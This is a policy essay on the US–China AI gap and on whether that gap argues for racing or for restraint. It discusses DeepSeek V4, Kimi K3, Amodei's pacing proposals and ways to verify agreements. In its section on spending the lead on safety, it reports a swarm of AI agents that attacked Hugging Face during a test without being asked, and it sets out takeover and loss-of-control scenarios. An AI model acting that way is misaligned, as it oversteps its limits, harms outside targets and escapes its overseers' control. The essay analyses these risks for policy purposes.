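In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through almost every industry. Its main targets, listed in Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan itself, State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), also calls for more computing power and a flourishing open-source ecosystem.

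China could meet every one of these targets without narrowing the gap between its models and American ones. A factory that adopts an AI agent presumably counts towards them even if the agent runs on a model eight months behind the best American one.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan notes that it is the first since the American chip controls. Many researchers thought the plan sounded confident. Meicen Sun recalls in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still felt that they were "doing the catching up".

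The consultancy Kreab found that the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits and has a separate chapter on computing power. Its *Weekly China Insight* (2026) interprets this as a shift from self-sufficiency in chips towards using AI throughout the economy. Word counts are weak evidence for such a shift, and the plan still lists chips among the technologies that deserve extraordinary measures. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, expected a large bet on robots and other AI systems. She warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that enthusiasm does not guarantee success.

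### DeepSeek's estimate in months

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it wrote in the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model's reasoning trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The company assessed other skills separately.

| Skill | How DeepSeek placed V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
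| Knowledge | Worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Work as an agent, public tests | Slightly worse than the leading closed models |
| Work as an agent, DeepSeek's own test | Better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to Opus 4.5 |
| Very long documents | Better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests |

DeepSeek did not show how it reached its estimate, but release dates allow a rough check. GPT-5.2, which V4 beat at reasoning, was about four months old, and GPT-5.4, which was slightly better than V4, was about two months old. These scores suggest a lag of two to four months, so if anything DeepSeek's estimate understated how close V4 was. The lag was longer on DeepSeek's own agent test, where V4 did not quite match Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. CAISI's estimate of eight months came from a different set of tests.

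The technical report also contains indirect evidence about chips. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times the estimate for V3, which came out 16 months earlier. If frontier training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they grew by a factor of six to nine in that time. DeepSeek's slower growth is consistent with a shortage of chips, but the estimate leaves out the later stages of training, and the company may have preferred to use its computing power for experiments or for serving users.

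DeepSeek also worked hard to make its models more efficient. When V4 Pro handles a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. Such reductions matter more to a company that struggles to serve its users than to one with plenty of chips.

### Reasons to claim a small gap or a large one

A Chinese developer that looks close to the frontier can win customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it plans to list its shares, investors may also pay more for them. Officials gain prestige, and some observers suspected that they influenced when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model came out the day before Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference calls the release "seemingly coordinated". A young woman at Moonshot's stand told Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America,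 that K3 was "the next DeepSeek moment".

A large gap is more useful to a developer that wants government money or better chips. But a complaint meant to get export controls relaxed, such as Liang Wenfeng's about chip bans, may instead strengthen the case for them if American supporters quote it as proof that the controls work.

Officials face a similar difficulty. Saying that China is far behind encourages Washington to keep its controls, and saying that it has caught up encourages Washington to tighten them. This may be one reason Xi avoids figures.

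DeepSeek admitted that V4 trailed American models, and Moonshot admitted the same about K3. Statements against the speaker's interest usually deserve more trust, but these admissions did the companies little harm. Both had published their models' weights, so outsiders would soon have found the weaknesses anyway.

### Open models and the Shanghai conference

In Shanghai, Xi spoke at length about a different gap, the one between countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. He asked how everyone could benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years and help with a weather warning system. By this measure, China is one of the leaders and can offer help instead of asking for it.

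He also urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This seems aimed at American export controls, though he didn't name them. He objected that such measures are unfair, not that they have failed. Making both complaints would weaken the first, because a country that does well without the best foreign chips has less reason to protest losing them. When Xi argues for domestic chips, he assumes that the restrictions hurt China.

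State media were blunter. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* reports that they accused the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain". On the day K3 came out, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that China wanted to build "another order" around open-source AI. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) praised China's technological achievements and said that no country can develop AI alone.

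A follower has a fairly strong case for releasing its models openly. A company that can't outspend the leader can let outside developers improve its models and build products on them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees an unusual chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology while cheap, open American models are scarce. Jin and colleagues add that a country is less vulnerable to being cut off by foreign suppliers if it has models it can run and adapt itself.

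China's support for openness predates the chip shortage. Jin and colleagues trace it to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and the previous five-year plan, both of which came before the American export controls of October 2022. The shortage may have strengthened that support.

The reasons for openness also weaken as the gap closes. A developer near the frontier gives away more when it publishes its weights, and Schaefer points out that larger models cost more to train and can do more damage if misused. Reuters had reported earlier in July that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. Arcesati, in her comment for DigiChina, was unsure whether the motive was fear of dangerous AI or fear of losing know-how.

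China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) that week, with 29 member countries. International governance offers China, which trails in chips and models, influence over standards before American companies set them in practice. Schaefer calls the offer to developing countries more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology bodies, but she wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success. Costigan doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its own politics. She gives the example of Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data.

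### Safety rules as China catches up

In Washington, David Sacks has cited the narrow gap as a reason to regulate less. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks it had the opposite effect in Beijing. She writes in DigiChina's collection on the Shanghai conference that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers saw foundation model safety as a distant problem and thought rules for applications were enough. As the models approached the frontier, leaders paid more attention to safety, partly because they wanted a credible claim to lead global governance.

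If Chinese officials expected American developers to encounter new dangers first, strict rules for foundation models would have seemed premature in 2023 and less premature in 2026. But Lu infers the officials' reasoning mostly from speeches, and the timing fits only loosely, because China's lag on Epoch AI's index was about a month longer when K3 came out than when R1 did.

The growing capability of AI everywhere could explain the change just as well. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned of AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws, citing Claude and GPT as examples. Those models would threaten Chinese networks no matter how far behind Chinese developers were.

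Official language on AI risk has become stronger. At the Politburo session in 2025, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, believe that no Chinese leader had called AI risks unprecedented before. In Shanghai, according to Arcesati, Xi made his first known reference to a loss of control over AI specifically. The passage on risk in the official English text is milder. In it, he asks countries to keep AI "always under human control".

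Binding rules have changed less since the generative AI measures of 2023. Wagner and Zhou wrote in 2025 that China's regulations dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. They also pointed to a national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, that has mechanisms similar to the monitoring and early warning that Xi requested. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published an initiative on global governance of AI agents. Lu still described the requirements for foundation models as "modest". Schaefer expected more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

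### General AI or wide use

American supporters of racing often assume that China is also racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Specialists who read the summary of the 2025 Politburo session disagreed about whether China is.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing thinks it can win the competition by using AI widely. She pointed out that after ChatGPT appeared, the government improved access to computing and data across the country instead of giving its key resources to a few companies trying to build AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the summary did not mention AGI or even large language models. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the kinds of AI that were then booming.

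Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The publication of K3's weights supports this, because a government that expected a decisive advantage from its best model would have good reason to stop a company from giving it away.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same summary as a sign of "game on for AI supremacy". He thinks that Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that Xi's demand for independent chips and software is their response. Costigan argues that officials would tacitly support AGI if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the AI Plus plan "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence", but its emphasis on foundational capabilities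 suggests wider ambitions.

Triolo's evidence shows that China wants to lead and to stop depending on American technology, but not that it has a project to build AGI first. However, a short official summary that omits the word AGI doesn't rule out such a project. Loke's evidence about where the resources went is stronger. Given that evidence and the AI Plus targets, the government's main aim is more likely to be getting AI widely used than building AGI first. Individual companies may have other aims.

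That aim might not last. Racing to AGI is hard with few advanced chips, so Beijing may have chosen its aim because of the shortage. If China had far more chips, Loke's reading would be supported if it still spread them across industries and regions, and Triolo's if the government gathered most of them for one or two frontier laboratories.

### Chinese statements in Washington, American statements in Beijing

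Translation can change how competitive a Chinese statement sounds. In the CSIS version of the Politburo summary, Xi says what China must do to "gain an advantage" in AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the phrase as "win superiority" in its version of the same text, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), and wrote in its introduction that Xi stressed the importance of superiority. The Chinese word, *youshi*, can mean either. The Georgetown version also leaves out the sentence about shortcomings and weaknesses. Xi would seem more confident and more ambitious to an American who read only that version.

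Journalists can add the rivalry with the U.S. themselves. A report on the session carried by Business Recorder quoted Xi's remark about recognising the gaps and said that China "vies with the U.S. for supremacy" in AI. Xinhua's summary contains no such comparison.

American officials also treat Beijing's inaction as evidence. The USCC bulletin notes that Chinese leaders had pressed companies over hardware but not over distillation, and predicts that DeepSeek's next model would probably use distillation too. The lack of pressure over distillation could reflect official approval or indifference. In 2024 the same commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Rendall et al.) to reach AGI first.

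In China, proposals like that become evidence of American intentions. Triolo writes that by April 2025 Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States intended to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. When American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, Beijing replied that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". Trump said that month, "Whoever wins AI, wins," which a Chinese official can quote when asking for more money for domestic chips.

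Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that China could still feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. American advocates of racing would then have much better evidence for their assumption that China is racing, evidence that their own campaign would have helped to produce.

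## Arguments for restraint from the same figures

People who want AI to slow down cite the same estimates of the American lead as people who want to race. Some see the lead as time that American developers could use to make AI safer. Others think a lead of a few months is too short to be worth racing for. Another argument, which hardly depends on the lead, is that frontier AI is advancing too fast for testing and lawmaking to keep up.

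### Spending the lead on safety

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known case for using the lead in this way. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because companies increasingly use it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

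His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. They will not fall behind if they slow down by no more than that lead.
3. They can use the extra time to make AI much safer.
4. They should therefore slow down, within that limit.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the American lead over China. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at about seven months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a sequel published on 30 November, said American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a seven-month lead would cover between 29% and 58% of the delay he hopes for. The rest would have to come from a wider lead, slower Chinese progress or an agreement.

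Amodei wants to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes a scenario in which closing such loopholes produces a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the delay almost exactly. But Amodei expects dangerous swarms within a year, so export controls that take three years to work can't make room for a slowdown in 2027.

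China might also slow down without meaning to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers save effort by "drafting", like cyclists in a leader's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draft.

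The larger figure starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose estimate ChinaTalk uses, finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by half. There is little direct evidence on distillation, so this reduction could easily be wrong.

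By the earlier slowdown arithmetic, a seven-month lead allows a 12-month delay if about 40% of China's pace depends on American progress, and a 24-month delay if about 70% does. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest the dependence is large, but they measure the months China has already gained rather than the share of its current pace that depends on American progress. The dependence may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data because of its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China as much.

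### Whether the time would make AI safer

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the newest models to study, so a slowdown delays their work too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. He compares working on their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A sceptic could say that researchers in 2029 will think the same about the models of 2026.

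The best answer is that researchers have plenty to do in response to the recent failures. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists weaknesses in monitoring, data management and sandboxing (isolating a system while it runs) that Amodei wants companies to fix. Engineers don't need a stronger model to fix these. Amodei's plan also lets companies keep training new models, but more slowly.

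People who want more restraint than Amodei does raise a harder objection. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also doubts that good engineering practice and moderate caution would be enough. If they are right, the United States can't make AI safe within any lead it is likely to have, and would need China to slow down as well.

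### A lead in chips

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for measuring the American lead by computing power rather than by models. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, with equally good models, the American laboratory would do research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. On that basis, the United States could limit its research computing to twice China's, still advance about 1.4 times as fast, and use its other chips for safety, security and serving users.

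He adds that a steadier pace might not take any longer, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. That is possible, but it assumes that going more slowly would have prevented those setbacks.

The advantage in chips gives the United States more room to slow down than the lead in released models does, but it is hard to convert into months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, while IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage equals 13 months. On IFP's figures, if every doubling adds the same amount of time, an American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months. The advantage would also be much less useful if China could steal or copy what the extra chips produced. Parrack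 makes this point and regards time to improve security as one of the main benefits of a slower pace.

### A lead too short to race for

A short lag can also be a reason not to race.

1. Chinese developers match each new American model within months.
2. Winning a race would therefore give the United States only a brief advantage.
3. Racing makes war and loss of control over AI more likely.
4. An agreement could delay dangerous AI for longer than that advantage would last.
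5. The United States should therefore seek an agreement instead of racing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, one of the main statements of this position, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that espionage could soon erase an advantage, and that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. In October 2026 they and Matthew Rendall gave a fuller account of the dangers, which they divide into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

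Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of such a decision, is a precedent. They also point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two countries might each expect to win a war. One might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would add to the tension there.

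They doubt that either country would deliberately start a war to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one country had clear evidence that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

The evidence on loss of control is mostly expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but not that they can forecast whether such AI will emerge.

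Barnett and Scher compare an American national project to win the race with an internationally agreed halt. They rate the project's risks of war, loss of control and a lasting bad regime as high, and its risk of misuse as low. They rate the halt's risk of a lasting bad regime as medium and the other three risks as low. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They also think making AI safe could take decades, which is more time than any plausible lead would provide.

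The weakest premise is that advantages will stay brief, because an intelligence explosion could break with past trends.

### Can anyone verify an agreement?

Supporters of racing object that neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Rendall and colleagues give the difficulty of counting AI capabilities as a reason to fear a race, but it also strengthens this objection, because inspectors would have the same trouble counting them as generals would.

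According to Kumari, Amodei also worries that a broad limit on the pace of AI would give each side an enormous incentive to cheat. He would want strong verification, or an agreement so limited that a cheater could not gain an overwhelming military advantage. The options he considers include bans on particular dangerous uses, tests for acute risks, a global standards body and possibly a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

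Inspectors don't have to catch every violation immediately. Suppose both countries agree to work at half pace and China secretly returns to full speed. It would gain half a month on the United States every month, so a seven-month American lead would last through 14 months of undetected cheating. This arithmetic assumes that cheating doesn't keep speeding up the cheater's progress, as recursive self-improvement might. An agreement on recursive self-improvement would therefore need much quicker detection than one on ordinary model training.

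Barnett and Scher also note that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly visible for now. They want governments to build the means to enforce a halt before deciding whether to use them. IFP more modestly recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways to verify limits.

### Does influence depend on being ahead?

Another reply is that only a country in the lead can shape the rules for AI. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the leading country "will shape the 21st-century global order" and that its AI would spread either democratic or authoritarian values. Anthropic likewise writes that democracies "must lead" in developing and deploying AI. If this is right, even a lead of a few months could be valuable, because standards set in that time might last for decades.

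In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation while its models trailed American ones, which is some evidence for his view. If being ahead does bring influence, the United States could use that influence to negotiate, and it would have a reason to do so early if it expected its lead to shrink.

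### A frontier that outruns tests and laws

The argument from speed has no premise about the size of the lead.

1. Models improve faster than testers can evaluate them and legislators can respond.
2. Developers who go ahead anyway can't know how dangerous their models are.
3. An accident with an American model would do the same harm whatever China was doing.
4. American developers should therefore slow down even if China does not.

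In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Testing has fallen behind too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that proposed rules rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. Tests designed for today's models could be out of date before the assessors are trained.

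Supporters of racing answer that if careful developers slow down alone, less scrupulous ones will reach the dangerous capabilities first. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The same problem exists inside the United States. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, not long before Anthropic paused the general release of its own.

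AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese developers progress faster by copying American ones ("drafting"). This becomes less persuasive as Chinese developers catch up and have less to copy. The argument from speed can therefore justify starting to slow down however far behind China is, but a government would need to know the size of the lag to decide how long to continue alone.

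A further, practical objection comes from Nathan Lambert, who argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on its speed hard to enforce. Amodei's November sequel partly avoids this problem by proposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones, except for safety work. Inspectors can check a waiting period more easily than they can measure capabilities, but someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger it.

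According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video startup, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulator, and that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors. His objection is unrelated to China.

### How much delay the proposals would buy

Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate what several of these measures would achieve. For the waiting periods in the table, the lower figure is the delay before AI can fully automate AI research, and the higher figure is the delay before it can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last row shows what Amodei hopes for, not a forecast.

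| Measure | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to train one model six weeks later | 2 to 3 days | about 1% |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 to 4 weeks | 7% to 13% |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 29% to 71% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 to 24 months | 171% to 343% |

Anthropic has adopted the first two measures. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days. Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial". In Lifland's model it has almost no effect because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. All his figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He favours a much longer slowdown.

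If the estimates are roughly right, Congress could require a waiting period without letting China overtake the United States, even if China did not slow down. But the waiting period would provide less than half of Amodei's lower figure of one year.

### Conditional restraint

Amodei supports both a slowdown and export controls, but the controls could make the agreement he also wants harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China" from global AI governance. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to avoid provoking a race, and Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei seeks. But a larger lead would let the United States accept an agreement with imperfect verification, because discovering cheating late would be less dangerous.

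Lifland would make restraint depend on China's response. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiations. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This policy needs far better measurements than anyone has now. Kimi K3's lag was uncertain by several months, and a government relying on such an estimate could easily move too fast or lose its lead without noticing.

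The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. It had previously published a plan that began with international coordination.

ChinaTalk considers delaying the public release of finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap between them might not change much. The delay could give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers got a powerful model. But it would not slow capability growth inside the laboratories, where Amodei expects recursive self-improvement to happen.

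### What followed

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, they asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Their request is about how fast AI is taking over its own development, so it would make sense however long the lag is.

After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI. Kumari reports that the risks he named were loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. He did not present the gap with China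 as a reason.

President Trump did refer to the gap, but he gave no figure, and his remarks would fit a lead of two months or two years. He said that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Later in September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

The Trump administration did agree to talks. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the administration announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these terms depends on the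 size of the American lead or limits how fast a company may develop AI.

In his November sequel, Amodei used the lead of 6 to 12 months over China, and the even smaller gaps between American companies, to show how damaging a six-week delay could be. He also concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his reason was that a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

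## Why the same figures support opposite policies

David Sacks cited an American lead of six to nine months as a reason to regulate AI less, and Dario Amodei cited a lead of six to twelve months while arguing for a slower pace. They could disagree without either misreading the figures, because the size of the lead affects how easily the United States could lose it, but the choice between racing and restraint also depends on how bad that loss would be, how much danger haste adds, and how much time precautions take.

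### Four arguments from two measurements

Advocates have argued for racing and for restraint from a wide gap, and for both from a narrow one.

| | For racing | For restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Excessive regulation would undermine American leadership (a technology trade group, 2023) | The United States can regulate without being set back (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) |
| Narrow gap | Every month counts, so the country can't afford rules that cost months (Sacks, 2026) | Leads disappear within months, so they aren't worth giving up safety for (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*) |

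The two arguments in the bottom row could even use the same statistic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that speed gives no lasting advantage. Sacks could cite the same fall as evidence of an emergency. The percentages can't settle the disagreement because it depends on what happens to a country that loses a small lead, which they don't measure.

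The columns raise a different doubt, about whether the gap is really anyone's reason.

### A reversal test

If a speaker would have recommended the same policy given the opposite measurement, the measurement is not what supports that policy. Nobody can observe what the speaker would have said, but comparing their statements from times when the measurements differed comes fairly close.

Sacks argued for lighter regulation in January 2025, when China's lag on Epoch AI's index was about four months, in March 2026, when it was more than seven and a half, and in July 2026, when it was about five. His conclusion stayed the same while the lag nearly doubled and then shrank. All three lags are short, though, so a lag of several years might still change his mind.

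Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a race when the American lead was larger. He published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a month after China's lag had peaked at 14 months. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues), because the United States could use part of it to work on safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also thought a lead of only months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. His policy responds to the lead, but he would stop racing only when victory was certain, which no published estimate of the lag can show.

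Amodei went from opposing a pause in July 2023 to proposing a slowdown in September 2026, although the lead had shrunk in the meantime. The measured lead limits how long he wants to slow down, but it is not his reason for supporting a slowdown.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against racing in July 2025, when China was about four months behind the United States, and again with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, when the gap had grown to almost seven months. A long and durable American lead would weaken their premise that winning brings only a brief advantage, but not their arguments about war and loss of control.

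A policy that fails this test can still be right. Someone who opposes racing because AI might escape human control has no reason to change her mind when a benchmark score changes. But if she presents the score as her reason, an opponent can waste effort disputing a number her conclusion doesn't depend on.

### Comparing two expected losses

The choice becomes clearer as an inequality. Restraint is better than racing when

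a × A > r × R

Here a is how much restraint lowers the chance of a serious accident, and A is the loss from that accident. The variable r is how much restraint raises the chance that a rival takes the lead, and R is the loss if it does.

Each bridging premise affects one or more of these terms. The danger that haste adds determines a. The harm of a rival's lead is R, which is much larger if the race has an end, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, than if the loser can catch up later. The value of r depends on how many months the rules would delay a country and on the size of its lead, since a three-month delay is much more likely to end a six-month lead than a three-year one. It also depends on the rival's response, and could fall to almost nothing if the rival slowed down too.

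Suppose the delay lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%, so a is 2 percentage points. Suppose the delay also raises the chance that a rival leads, by half a point if the gap is wide and by 10 points if it is narrow. The table shows the expected loss that restraint avoids, followed by the expected loss it adds. All the numbers are invented.

| Loss from an accident | Loss from a rival's lead | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
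|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 against 0.25: restrain | 2 against 5: race |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 against 0.25: restrain | 20 against 5: restrain |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 against 5: race | 2 against 100: race |

The gap determines the policy only in the first row, because in the other two rows one loss is so much larger than the other. With these probabilities, the gap matters only if an accident would be between a quarter as bad and five times as bad as a rival's lead. Two people whose views of the losses fall on opposite sides of that range could agree on every benchmark and still disagree about policy, whatever the gap.

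The other premises can matter as much as the gap. If the rule in the first row caused a delay of two weeks instead of three months, and r fell in proportion, the narrow-gap figure would drop from 5 to about 0.8, and restraint would be better even with a narrow gap. But a rival's lead could also make accidents more likely. If the rival's systems were 10 percentage points more likely to cause one, a 10-point rise in the chance that the rival leads would add one point of accident risk, cancelling half the benefit of restraint.

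A narrow gap can support either policy because it can affect both r and R. It raises r, since a small delay could now mean losing the lead, which is Sacks's concern. It may also be evidence that R is small, since a country that falls behind can apparently catch up within months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* relies on this second effect. If it reduced R from 50 to 10 in the first row, the narrow-gap comparison would be 2 against 1, which favors restraint. A wide gap can also affect both terms. It lowers r, but if it shows that leads last, losing one is worse.

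The inequality leaves out the benefits that a slowdown would delay, such as new medicines, and puts different kinds of losses on one scale. Some people would refuse to compare human extinction with a loss of political freedom. Officials who must choose a policy still make that comparison, even if they never write it down.

### Who believes what about the losses

Amadori and colleagues sort experts' published views into three groups, which differ mainly over these two losses. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power and keep control of the technology, so for them R is enormous and the danger of losing control is fairly small. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, so for them a × A is enormous. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance, so further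 measurements of its speed would not settle their dispute.

The third group expects AI to replace much human work without giving one country power over all others or ending civilisation. On this view, neither loss far outweighs the other, so this is where the size of the gap and the number of months rules would delay development are most likely to matter. The boundaries between the groups are not firm, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and many experts hedge between them.

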